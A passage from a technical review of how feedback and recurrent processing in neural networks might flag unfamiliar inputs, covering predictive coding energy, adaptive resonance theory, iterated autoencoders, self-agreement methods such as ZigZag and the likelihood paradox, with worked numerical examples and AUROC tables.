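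This work does not show whether an unfamiliar image raises the total at all. The researchers trained their network on an easy version of the dot task and tested it on much harder ones, where it stayed well above chance and ordinary feedforward networks struggled. That changed the difficulty, but the right answer was still yes or no. The studies of human confidence have the same limitation. Participants judged striped patterns, digits or photographs from categories they had been told about, and every stimulus had a correct answer among the options. Noise and blur made some stimuli hard to see but did not make them unfamiliar. Researchers could test stimuli with no correct answer by adding occasional letters to the digit task of Shekhar and colleagues, still asking for a digit, and checking whether confidence or response time distinguishes the letters from the digits.

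### When feedback settles on the wrong answer

Ernst and colleagues showed both a benefit and a risk of feedback in the same networks. On pictures of hidden digits, clothes and household objects, recurrent networks beat feedforward ones with a similar number of weights, and they sometimes corrected a wrong first guess in later steps. But when the networks saw an ambiguous picture after a clearer one, they tended to keep the earlier interpretation. Psychologists call this perceptual hysteresis, and people show it too. Someone who watches one shape slowly change into another keeps seeing the first shape for longer than someone who watches the change in reverse. In such cases the later steps do not examine the picture afresh, so a stable answer reflects the earlier picture as well as the current one.

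Illusions show that feedback can also create something that is absent from the image. In a Kanizsa figure, three black discs with wedges cut out of them sit at the corners of a triangle that isn't drawn. Most people see the triangle distinctly, with edges that run across blank paper. Ramírez-Haro, Moerel and colleagues (2026), in *The neural processes of illusory occlusion in object recognition*, review evidence that these edges depend on feedback that reaches V1 about 100 milliseconds after the figure appears. The edges are missing from the first sweep, but further processing adds them, and they remain when the viewer looks again.

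Ramírez-Haro and colleagues tested whether this false edge affects the recognition of real objects. They showed people partial pictures of objects that seemed to disappear behind an illusory triangle or square, and compared these with pictures in which the discs were turned to remove the illusion. In two behavioural experiments, with 112 and 55 people in the final analyses, the illusion made no difference to recognition. Recordings of electrical brain activity from 29 others gave the same result and showed that the objects became distinguishable earlier than the illusory figures did. The two kinds of feedback apparently ran in parallel, and an error in one had no visible effect on the other. This would be a drawback for a detector, because a system that monitored only the recognition of the object would get no sign that it had misperceived another part of the image. The researchers did not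 ask people how confident they were, but the illusion is a stable percept of something that does not exist, so a rule that treated stability as a mark of reliable perception would accept it.

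## Mismatch between expectation and input

Someone who takes a distant animal for a dog expects it to have four legs and a tail. If it spreads wings, the mismatch shows that the interpretation was wrong, even if "dog" had seemed the most likely answer. A machine can make a similar check by interpreting an input, generating the input it would expect under that interpretation, and measuring the difference between the two. This difference measures how well the best label fits the input, which comparing labels does not, so it could expose the scribble that only weakly resembles a 3.

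Researchers have built artificial neural networks based on two theories of the brain, predictive coding and adaptive resonance theory. In these networks, they can measure the mismatch between expectation and input and test whether it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is a theory that the brain's core function is to reduce the error in its own predictions. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) describes a hierarchy of layers, each predicting the activity of the layer below. The errors travel back up and change the higher layers' activity until the predictions improve. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) explains the version that Rao and Ballard proposed in 1999, in which one group of neurons at each level holds the current estimate and sends predictions down, while another sends errors up. The error neurons should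 be quiet when a stimulus is predictable and active when it is not.

Li, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Predictive Coding Model Detects Novelty on Different Levels of Representation Hierarchy*, found in simulations that error neurons responded more strongly to novel stimuli, as would be expected if recurrent processing runs differently on unfamiliar inputs. But they call a stimulus "novel" if the model has not seen that particular stimulus before, so a new photograph of a familiar breed of dog would count as novel even though it is in-distribution.

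In an artificial predictive coding network, each layer $l$ has a state $h_l$ and a prediction $\mu_l$ of that state, which comes from a neighbouring layer. Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, define the network's energy, apart from a constant, as the sum of the squared prediction errors:

$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{l} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(h_l - \mu_l)^2.$$

To process an input, the network holds it fixed and repeatedly nudges the other states to lower the energy, a stage called inference. During training, the network also adjusts its connection weights after each round of inference. According to *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (2026), researchers typically use about five inference steps per layer.

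A network with a single hidden state $h$ shows how this works. Suppose training has taught it to expect $h$ to be near 1 and to predict an input equal to $h$. For an input $x$, the energy is

$$\mathcal{F} = \tfrac{1}{2}(h-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-h)^2.$$

If the network starts at $h = 1$ and receives $x = 5$, the energy is 8. With a step size of 0.25, $h$ moves to 2, then to 2.5, and approaches 3, while the energy falls from 8 to 5 to 4.25 and approaches 4. The final state is a compromise between the network's expectation and its input. A more familiar input, $x = 1.4$, starts with an energy of 0.08 and ends at 0.04. Inference halves the energy in both cases, but the energy for the unfamiliar input is still a hundred times that for the familiar one.

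### Adaptive resonance theory

In predictive coding, the network adjusts its interpretation gradually. Adaptive resonance theory (ART), which Stephen Grossberg introduced in 1976, has the network accept or reject one interpretation at a time. Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, describe ART 1, the version that Gail Carpenter and Grossberg published in 1987 for inputs made of ones and zeros. The network stores a template for each category it has learned. When an input arrives, the category that responds most strongly becomes the first hypothesis, and the network compares its template $w$ with the input $x$:

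$$M = \frac{|x \wedge w|}{|x|}.$$

Here $x \wedge w$ has a one wherever both $x$ and $w$ have a one, and the bars denote the number of ones. The match $M$ is the share of the input's features that are also in the template. If $M$ reaches a threshold called the vigilance, the network accepts the category and updates its template. If not, it rules out that category for this input and tries the next best. If no stored category passes, it creates a new one.

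If an ART 1 network compares the input (1,1,0,1,0) with the template (1,1,0,0,0), the match is 2/3, because the template shares two of the input's three ones. A network with a vigilance of 0.6 accepts the category, while one with a vigilance of 0.8 rejects it and searches again. If the second network's only other category has the template (1,1,1,1,0), the search reaches that one next. This template responded slightly less strongly at first, because ART 1 favours templates with few ones, but it contains all three of the input's ones. Its match is therefore 1, and the network accepts it. Without this template, the network would have treated the input as something new.

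Most classifiers have no such option. An ART network could abstain whenever it would otherwise create a category, and the number of rejected categories could be a graded warning. *Distributed dual vigilance fuzzy adaptive resonance theory learns online, retrieves arbitrarily-shaped clusters* (2019) lists novelty detection among the uses of fuzzy ART, which applies nearly the same rule to continuous inputs.

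However, the match rule penalises only features that the input has and the template lacks. The input (1,0,0,0,0) therefore matches the template (1,1,0,0,0) perfectly, although half of the expected features are missing. This tolerance helps with partly hidden objects, but it also means that the system accepts any unfamiliar object whose few visible features all belong to a known one. A longer search also makes it more likely that an unfamiliar input will happen to fit a template.

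The result depends heavily on the vigilance, which Brito da Silva and colleagues call difficult to choose. Lower values produce broader categories that accept more inputs. The rule does not connect a vigilance of 0.8 to a particular error rate, so a system that had to keep its errors below 5% would need labelled examples to find the right value.

### The energy of predictive coding classifiers

Of the two kinds of predictive coding network, only the generative kind produces an expected input. Its predictions run from hidden causes to the image, while a classifier's run from the image to the label. Pinchetti and colleagues point out that if a classifier's output is left free, inference gives the same result as a single forward pass. Every state can then equal its prediction, so no error remains for any image, however unusual. The energy becomes informative only when the output is fixed to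 a label.

Pinchetti and colleagues tested whether this energy could detect unfamiliar images. They trained a classifier with three hidden layers on handwritten digits (MNIST), then gave it pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), handwritten letters (EMNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and letters in varied typefaces (notMNIST). The energy was clearly higher for all four than for digits, both before inference and after 100 inference steps. It was also a better detector than the network's ordinary confidence, most visibly among the quarter of images with the lowest scores.

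Inference seems to have contributed to this result. A forward pass sets every internal error to zero, so the energy before inference consists only of the mismatch at the output, and it closely followed the network's confidence. After inference had spread the error through the layers, energy and confidence agreed less, especially on images where confidence was low. But the test involved only one small classifier and simple grey images. The energy also depends on which label is fixed, and an image of a shoe has no correct label among the digits.

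*K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Cacioli trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each test image, Cacioli fixed each of the ten labels in turn, ran inference, and recorded the final energy. A large gap between the two lowest energies should indicate a reliable answer. After 25 rounds of training, this gap separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.766, compared with 0.871 for ordinary confidence from a single forward pass of the same network.

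Cacioli attributes this to inference barely changing the network's states, which moved by roughly 0.0001 each on average over 13 steps. The energy for a label was therefore close to the mismatch between the features from the forward pass and those the network associated with that label. Training had already shaped the ordinary output to reflect this mismatch. The energies of lower layers added variation that was not trained to track correctness. Adding random noise to the inference steps made the states move more but worsened the score.

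The study used one training run and 1,280 test images. It concerned wrong answers on familiar kinds of image, so it doesn't contradict the result on unfamiliar ones. Cacioli also excludes generative networks from the explanation. But the finding is relevant to any proposal that relies on inference steps. Cacioli had planned to test whether those steps gave information about reliability that a forward pass lacks, but dropped the plan after finding that inference in this kind of network was practically a forward pass.

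Prediction error has a different weakness when the input is a video, because it can be high for familiar events that are hard to predict. Cardoni and Leroux (2026), in *Single State Update Predictive Coding training for Time Series Forecasting*, had a network predict the next frame of a digit moving across a black background and used the error as an anomaly score. The score rose when the digit suddenly changed direction or turned into another digit. It also rose each time the digit bounced off the edge, which happened regularly. The score alone does not distinguish these bounces from real anomalies.

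### Feedback that restores an image

Several networks generate a version of the input and process that version again. In *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) gave an image classifier feedback connections that generate expected image features from its estimate of the label. At each step, the network moves its current features part of the way towards the expected ones and classifies again. The goal is self-consistency, a state in which the label, the features and some intermediate variables each follow from the others. The researchers hypothesised that a familiar image would be self-consistent after the first pass and that an unfamiliar one would need feedback.

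The network was trained on ordinary pictures of clothing and tested on pictures with small changes designed to cause errors. Feedback made it more accurate on these pictures and corrected some wrong first answers. Larger changes needed more iterations before the network reached a consistent answer, so the number of iterations might serve as a warning. But every picture still showed a known type of clothing. The feedback worked by moving the altered image back towards its original, and the network has learned no original to move towards for an unknown type of object.

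*Reconstruction-guided attention improves the robustness and shape processing of neural networks* (2022) describes a network that repeatedly reconstructs an object and uses the reconstruction to direct its attention. On handwritten digits with 15 kinds of distortion, it was more accurate on average than the other models tested, but it also sometimes "hallucinated" a pattern in pure noise. Once a network has found a digit in noise, its expectation and its interpretation agree, so a test of self-consistency would not detect the error.

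### Autoencoders applied repeatedly

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. In *Autoencoder Attractors for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dias Da Cruz, Taetz and colleagues (2022) fed the reconstruction back in as input. After long training, images close to the training data should move towards stable reconstructions of the right class, whereas unfamiliar images may drift towards different classes. To detect this drift, they processed each image 20 times, randomly switching off a different set of units each time (dropout). They classified the code from the last pass and used the entropy of the averaged class probabilities as the suspicion score. The score measures uncertainty about the class after reconstruction and does not use the reconstruction error.

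The researchers also removed the repetition, so each run used only one pass through the autoencoder. The table gives the AUROC for one and two passes, and for two standard methods that use no reconstruction: a classifier with dropout and an ensemble of ten classifiers.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | One pass | Two passes | Dropout classifier | Ensemble |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.615 | 0.745 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
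| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.854 | 0.902 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.560 | 0.775 | 0.749 | 0.776 |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.812 | 0.763 |
| Car rear seats | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.734 | 0.954 | 0.746 | 0.777 |

A second pass usually helped, sometimes a lot. With traffic signs and car seats, the method was roughly level with the standard ones after one pass and clearly better after two. With handwritten digits, the standard methods remained far ahead. The worst case was Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters that look more like digits than images of clothing do. The AUROC was 0.326 with one pass, which is worse than guessing, and 0.644 with two, while the dropout classifier reached 0.934.

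In a more realistic test, the researchers placed everyday objects such as bags and dogs on the seats of the same car model. The correct classification for those seats was "empty". The network's uncertainty separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.586 for a single pass. All the images in these experiments were greyscale and 64 pixels wide, and most comparisons used about 2,500 familiar and 2,500 unfamiliar images.

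Each new pass receives only the previous reconstruction, so lost details stay lost. This may help detection, because an image that loses its unusual features may drift in a different direction on each run. But Dias Da Cruz and colleagues note that the network may also remove those features reliably. All 20 runs would then agree on a known class, and the score would be low.

### Classifiers composed with their own reconstructions

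Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021), in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, built the reconstruction into the classifier. They trained a second network to turn the activity of any of its layers back into an image. The classifier then processes that image, producing new activity to decode, and the cycle repeats. Choosing a layer at random in each round gives many possible paths. Each path ends in a vote for a label, and the entropy of the votes is the suspicion score.

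When the training data were handwritten digits and the unfamiliar images showed clothing, the method's AUROC was 0.812, compared with 0.888 for dropout. When the training data were celebrity faces from CelebA, the method detected digits better than dropout did (0.647 against 0.548), but neither result was good. In the hardest test, the researchers left every face with a certain attribute, such as a hat, blond hair or baldness, out of the training data and tested whether the network could detect those faces. The alternatives scored between 0.50 and 0.53, and the method scored between 0.59 and 0.62, which is still too low to be of much use for abstention.

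On familiar images, the method reduced expected calibration error by about 70% for digits and 30% for faces compared with a standard network, with no loss of accuracy. Dropout lowered accuracy on digits from 97.1% to 91.3%.

The ensembles in this study detected clothing with a surprisingly low AUROC of 0.534, whereas those of Dias Da Cruz and colleagues reached 0.895 on the same two datasets. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues counted only each network's chosen label, which discards any uncertainty within a single network. If five networks each choose "7" with a probability of 0.4, the vote is unanimous and the uncertainty score is zero. Averaging the probabilities would have preserved the uncertainty. The advantage over ensembles that Wu and colleagues reported may therefore owe a good deal to how they scored the ensembles.

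### Energy-based transformers

Researchers have also applied the idea to text. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, trained a language model that takes a passage $x$ and a candidate prediction $\hat{y}$ of the next word, and returns one number, the energy $E(x,\hat{y})$. Low energy means that the prediction fits the passage well. The model starts from a random prediction and improves it step by step:

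$$\hat{y}_{i+1} = \hat{y}_i - \alpha \nabla_{\hat{y}} E(x,\hat{y}_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. It can also produce several predictions in this way and keep the one with the lowest energy.

On text unlike its training data, extra computation improved the model's predictions by up to 29%. The improvement grew roughly in proportion to how unfamiliar the text was, measured by how much worse the model predicted it than its training text. In example sentences, the energy quickly fell to low levels for common words such as "the" and "but", while for words such as "fox" and "problem" it stayed higher and did not settle. The energy reflected how hard a word was to predict. But even in familiar text, a word is often hard to predict because many words would fit (aleatoric uncertainty). The experiments did not use the energy to detect unfamiliar passages.

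The way the model learns is also a reason for caution. Its training rewards good final predictions, and these depend only on how the energy changes with $\hat{y}$. Adding any quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the passage alone would change the energy without changing a single prediction:

$$\nabla_{\hat{y}}\big[E(x,\hat{y}) + c(x)\big] = \nabla_{\hat{y}} E(x,\hat{y}).$$

Training therefore does not determine how the energies of two different passages compare. The energy can rank predictions for one passage, but a single threshold may mean different things for different passages. The fall in energy from the first step to the last avoids this problem because $c(x)$ cancels out.

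### Unfamiliar inputs that fit the model well

Detectors of this kind all depend on a model of familiar data fitting unfamiliar data badly, but often it fits well. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) cites the examples that made this problem widely known. Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs could assign higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Models trained on clothing images did the same with handwritten digits. A detector that flagged low-likelihood inputs would have been more likely to flag the familiar images than the unfamiliar ones.

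Part of the explanation is that simple images tend to get high likelihoods. *Resultant* (2024) describes an analysis that splits the average log-likelihood into two terms. If inputs come from a distribution $Q$ and the model's distribution is $p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p(x)] = -H(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p).$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how varied the inputs are, and the divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far they are from what the model learned. Suppose familiar images have an entropy of 5 and the model has learned them perfectly, so the divergence is zero and their average log-likelihood is −5. Unfamiliar images with an entropy of 1 and a divergence of 2 have an average log-likelihood of −3, which is higher despite the larger divergence because the images are less varied.

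*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why a model never generates the images it rates as most likely. Likelihood here is a density, and a region with a high density can contain almost no probability if it is small enough. For example, a density of 1,000 over an interval one millionth of a unit long contains a probability of only one in a thousand. In images with thousands of pixels, such regions can be far smaller. The paper's detector therefore combines the likelihood with an estimate of how many directions the data can vary in around the input, and it matched or surpassed the best results from the same types of model.

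Other remedies get much of their information from elsewhere. One compares the model's likelihood with that from a second model of unfamiliar data, which requires guessing in advance what such data might look like. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, disturbs each input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar examples, which restores the expected order of likelihoods. The method restored this order even when the model received only noise in place of the image, so in that case the information about familiarity must have come from the comparison with the stored examples.

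Reconstruction can fail in the same way. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that variational autoencoders, which learn a probability distribution over their codes, can reconstruct unfamiliar images perfectly. A network that has learned to reproduce strokes and edges can combine them into shapes that were not in its training data.

These failures make the positive result from Pinchetti and colleagues less reassuring. Their familiar images were handwritten digits, which are very simple, so the unfamiliar ones were at least as complex. Most of the known failures occur when a model is trained on complex data and then given simpler unfamiliar data. In the autoencoder experiments, the one pairing in the table that a second pass did not improve was also of this kind, with clothing as the familiar data and digits as the unfamiliar data.

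### What inference does to the alarm

Inference reduces prediction error, so it weakens the signal for a detector that relies on the error left afterward. How much it weakens the signal depends on how flexible the model is. For example, a model of two-pixel pictures might learn that both pixels have the same brightness, usually about 1. It represents each picture by one number $h$, predicts the pixels $(h, h)$, and only weakly constrains $h$. The picture (1, 3) breaks the rule. The best fit is $h = 2$, which leaves an error of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$, however long inference runs. The picture (5, 5) is much further from the training data but obeys the rule. If the model's first guess is $h = 2$, the error starts at 9 and falls to zero, so the final error gives no sign that the picture is unusual.

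The size of the fall could serve as the warning instead. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, proposed a score of this kind for variational autoencoders. The encoder, the part that produces the code, makes a quick first estimate $\tau_0(x)$ of the distribution of codes for an image. The method then searches for the estimate that suits that one image best and measures the improvement:

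$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{\tau} L(x;\tau) - L(x;\tau_0(x)),$$

where $L$ is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Training has made the first estimate good for familiar images, so further search should improve it only slightly. For an unfamiliar image, the first estimate may be poor even though a good one exists. Xiao and colleagues report that this score gave the best overall detection results for variational autoencoders in their comparison, where many earlier methods failed.

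In the two-pixel example, this score would catch (5, 5), whose error falls by 9. It would miss (1, 3) if the first guess were already $h = 2$, because further inference would not reduce the error. The remaining error would catch (1, 3) but miss (5, 5), so a detector would do better to record both measures. Even then, a large fall in error shows only that the first guess was poor, which can also happen with a familiar object in fog.

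## Agreement between successive answers

A network can also check its answer without reconstructing the input. It answers once, then answers again when given the same input together with its first answer. The distance between the two answers is the suspicion score. This is the most direct form of re-examination, and it also suits tasks such as predicting a car's drag, where the network outputs a number and has no expected input to generate.

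### Two passes through one network

*ZigZag* (2022) introduced a version that works with almost any kind of network. The network $f$ gets a slot for a second input beside the ordinary input $x$. During training, the slot holds either the correct answer $y$ or a neutral value, written 0, that gives no hint. The network has to return the correct answer in both cases, so training minimises

$$L = \|f(x,0) - y\| + \|f(x,y) - y\|,$$

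where the bars stand for whatever measure of error suits the task. In use, nobody knows the correct answer. The network therefore runs once with the neutral value and once with its own first answer in the slot, and the score $u$ is the distance between the two results:

$$y_0 = f(x,0), \qquad y_1 = f(x,y_0), \qquad u = \|y_1 - y_0\|.$$

Suppose a classifier with three labels first gives them probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). If its second answer is (0.68, 0.22, 0.10), the distance between the two answers is $\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.02^2}$, or about 0.03. If the second answer is (0.30, 0.50, 0.20), the distance is about 0.51, and the most probable label has also changed.

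The method depends on whether the pair of input and first answer resembles the pairs the network was trained on. For a familiar input, the first answer is usually close to the correct one, so the pair resembles the training pairs and the network returns nearly the same answer again. For an unfamiliar input, the first answer is probably wrong. The network has never trained on such a pair, so its second answer should be hard to predict.

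Lightning UQ Box's *ZigZag*, the documentation for an independent implementation, notes that an input-answer pair can be unusual because the input is unfamiliar or because the answer is wrong. The score therefore mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. For example, an ambiguous digit misread as a 7 also makes an unusual pair. Classification adds a complication because training labels assign all probability to one class, as in (1, 0, 0). A reasonable first answer of (0.5, 0.5, 0) to an ambiguous digit is therefore unlike any label the network received as input during training.

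The method's main attraction is speed, since it needs only two forward passes per input. Deep ensembles and similar methods are slow because, as *ZigZag* points out, they need many passes.

### Following a longer run of answers

Some networks refine their output by repeatedly feeding it back in as input. They start from a blank answer and produce a series of answers $y_i = f(x, y_{i-1})$. In *Enabling Uncertainty Estimation in Iterative Neural Networks*, Durasov, Oner and colleagues (2024) trained the network to make every answer in the series correct, and used the variance across the answers as the uncertainty score. For a network that draws a map, they computed the variance at each pixel and averaged it over the image.

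Their justification comes from denoising autoencoders, networks that learn to remove noise from data. Such a network tends to move its input towards more probable data. By analogy, each new round should move the answer uphill on the probability $p(y \mid x)$ that the model assigns to an answer:

$$y_{i+1} - y_i \propto \frac{\partial \log p(y_i \mid x)}{\partial y_i}.$$

For a clear, familiar input, the probability distribution has a sharp peak, and successive answers reach it quickly. For noisy data, the peak is broader and the answers take longer to reach it. For an unfamiliar input, Durasov and colleagues expect a flatter distribution and answers that behave in a "somewhat random" way.

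The last step doesn't follow from the equation. Where the slope is near zero, the answer should barely move. Suppose the correct answer is 1 and the run starts from 0. If the network closes the whole gap in the first round, its answers are 1, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0. If it closes half the remaining gap each round, they are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, with a variance of about 0.024. If it closes only 1% each round, they are roughly 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, with a variance below 0.0001, even though the final answer is almost entirely wrong. Restarting from a different first answer would expose the problem. This check is related to path independence.

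Any variation between successive answers on unfamiliar inputs must therefore come from irregularities in the network itself. Durasov and colleagues demonstrated such irregularities in a small network that takes a single number as input. Successive answers matched within the training range of 0 to 1 and oscillated outside it. The pattern of oscillation changed with the type of unit in the network and with its initial weights. They conclude that large variation always indicates a probable error, but one of their own examples suggests an exception. On an aerial photograph, a road under trees produced high variance before the network traced it correctly. A detector also needs small variation to indicate a safe answer, and the demonstration does not establish this.

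The measured results are better than the theory. The table gives the AUROC for the run's variance, an ensemble of five ordinary networks, and dropout.

| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Variance of the run | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aerial images of cities and of rural areas | 0.671 | 0.670 | 0.613 |
| Ordinary and high-performance aerofoils | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary and high-performance cars | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
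| Digits and clothing, convolutional network | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.944 |
| Digits and clothing, fully connected network | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.615 |

In the road experiment, the network learned to map roads in satellite images of cities and was then tested on images from Massachusetts, mostly of countryside. Detection was weak, with an AUROC of 0.67. Yet the variance correlated well with the network's actual error, at 0.75 on the city collection and 0.87 on the Massachusetts one, compared with 0.79 and 0.76 for the ensemble. This is probably because many rural images are easy to map even though they come from a different distribution. A system that abstains to avoid mistakes should answer those images, so the low detection score matters less for that purpose.

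A network predicted how air flows around aerofoils and cars. The researchers set aside the 200 shapes with the best aerodynamic performance as unfamiliar inputs. The network's answers generally took more rounds to settle for these shapes than for ordinary ones. This supports using settling time to detect unfamiliar inputs, at least when they are better versions of a known kind of object rather than a new kind.

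On roads, the method took 2.7 times as long to run as a single ordinary network, while the ensemble took five times as long. Durasov and colleagues also built an ensemble of iterative networks, which raised the AUROC on roads to only 0.684 and took 14 times as long to train as a single network.

### Agreement that costs nothing

Both methods depend on the network changing its answer on unfamiliar inputs, but training doesn't require it to. A network could ignore the slot and give the same output $g(x)$ whatever answer is fed back. If $g$ fits the training data perfectly, both terms of the *ZigZag* loss are zero. But the second answer always equals the first, so the score is zero for every input, however unusual.

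A network does just as well in training if it works out an answer from the image when the slot is empty and otherwise copies the slot. The score is again zero for every input. Copying a correct answer from the slot is much easier than recognising the image, so training may well favour this solution. Useful disagreement appears only when a network has learned something between these extremes, and the loss does not determine what that will be. Self-checking by language models has a similar weakness, since a model can repeat a wrong answer.

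*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with *ZigZag*, works out when a fed-back answer does carry information about what the model doesn't know. It takes a method that Johnson and colleagues proposed for classification and extends it to tasks with numerical answers. The method requires two independent measurements of the correct answer for each training input. The model predicts the first measurement, then receives it and predicts the second.

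Suppose a model expects the measurement for a certain wing to be either 0 or 10, with equal chances. It might be confusing two designs, one that always measures 0 and another that always measures 10. A first measurement of 0 would then identify the design, and the model should predict 0 for the second. Alternatively, there might be only one design whose measurements jump between 0 and 10 at random. In that case the first measurement reveals nothing, and the model should still predict 5 on average. The covariance of the two measurements separates the cases:

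$$\mathrm{cov}(x) = \mathbb{E}[y_1 y_2] - \mathbb{E}[y_1]\,\mathbb{E}[y_2].$$

The covariance is $50 - 25 = 25$ when the model confuses two designs and $25 - 25 = 0$ when the measurements are random, so it measures only the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

Most datasets contain one label per input. If researchers use the same label twice, the best prediction of the second measurement is a copy of the first, and the covariance is 25 in both cases. Foglia and colleagues prove that training this way can estimate total uncertainty but cannot separate its epistemic and aleatoric parts. *ZigZag* also trains with a single label, and its score is a distance instead of a covariance, so perfect copying would reduce it to zero in both cases. The score can therefore be useful only if the network copies imperfectly. Even with two measurements, the proofs hold only for a calibrated model. Calibration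 is defined over the distribution that supplies the data, so the proofs offer no guarantee for inputs from other distributions.

### Networks that fall back on a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks' outputs moved closer to a constant as test inputs shifted further from the training data, which challenges the assumption that networks behave erratically on such inputs. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. They measured the size of each shift by how easily a simple classifier could tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The constant was roughly the best prediction a network could make without seeing its input. For a classifier with ten equally common labels, that is a probability of 0.1 for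 each.

This seems to happen because the later layers of a trained network respond mainly to the few directions in which familiar inputs vary. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until quantities in the network that don't depend on the input dominate the output.

These networks did not take an earlier answer as input, but a similar effect could seriously weaken self-agreement as a warning sign. If both passes drift towards the same constant, they also drift towards each other, so the distance between them could rise for slightly unfamiliar inputs and fall again for very unfamiliar ones. In a classifier with ten equally common labels, ordinary confidence would still give a warning, because every label would have a probability of only 0.1. Kang and colleagues used the effect for abstention by training networks to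 predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for choosing any one of ten equally common labels blindly is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so a network that reverts to predicting average rewards abstains, and it needs only a single pass to do so.

A network that predicts only a number offers no such protection, because its constant is the average of the training data, which looks like a normal answer. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that this can be more dangerous than an absurd prediction, because a plausible number arouses less suspicion. An agreement score would add to the false reassurance if both passes returned the same average.

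Kang and colleagues' finding is limited to shifts in which the known labels still applied, and they found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to cause errors. It also concerns inputs with many dimensions, whereas the oscillating network of Durasov and colleagues took a single number as input. Some large networks do become less stable under a moderate shift, as the slower settling on unusual aerofoils and cars shows. But which of the two behaviours occurs depends on the network and the shift, and a user who sees two matching answers cannot tell whether the network recognised the input or gave a default answer.

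### Asking why not another label

A second stage can examine every possible answer instead of just the one the network gave. In *Introspective Learning*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022) compute a gradient for each label, which shows how the weights in the network's last layer would have to change to make that label more likely. A small second network uses these gradients to make the final prediction. If the first network classifies a picture as a spoonbill, the gradients indicate what separates that answer from "flamingo" or "crane".

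With the usual loss for classifiers, called cross-entropy, the gradient for the weights $W_j$ of label $j$ has a simple form. If $\phi$ stands for the features that enter the last layer, $p_j$ for the probability of label $j$, and $k$ for the label under consideration, then

$$\nabla_{W_j} J = (p_j - \mathbb{1}[j=k])\,\phi,$$

where the term in brackets equals 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. For probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the second label, the features are multiplied by 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. The second network therefore receives the original features and probabilities in a new combination, but no fresh evidence from the image. Details that the early layers discarded stay lost. Prabhushankar and AlRegib give this as the reason why their method helped with blur but did little for accuracy when they changed an image's brightness or contrast.

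The first network was trained on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. On clean test images, the second stage made almost no difference. On distorted images, it raised one network's accuracy from 67.9% to 71.4% and cut calibration error across networks by 42%. Calibration improved even for changes in brightness, where accuracy did not. This is evidence that a second stage can make a network's confidence more reliable under shift, though only for pictures whose correct label is one the network can choose.

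The results on unfamiliar images were mixed. The table compares the AUROC of two detectors on the original network and on the second stage. One detector uses ordinary confidence, and the other is ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues.

| Unfamiliar images | Confidence, original | Confidence, second stage | ODIN, original | ODIN, second stage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Textures | 0.886 | 0.978 | 0.849 | 0.919 |
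| House numbers | 0.894 | 0.912 | 0.835 | 0.911 |
| Places | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.910 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.987 | 0.959 |

The second stage helped most with textures and house numbers, which look least like CIFAR-10 photographs. It made both detectors worse on LSUN scenes. When ODIN's threshold was set to pass 95% of familiar images, the share of LSUN scenes that also passed rose from 7% to 24%. Prabhushankar and AlRegib warn that the second network's output depends on the first's, so any bias in the first grows stronger. They suggest having a person intervene between the two stages in sensitive applications.

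Gradients can also measure uncertainty without a second answer. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* starts from the idea that a prediction is uncertain if a small change in the weights would change it a lot. If the uncertainty in every weight is independent and has the same variance $\sigma^2$, the uncertainty of a prediction $f(x)$ is approximately

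$$\sigma^2\,\|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|^2,$$

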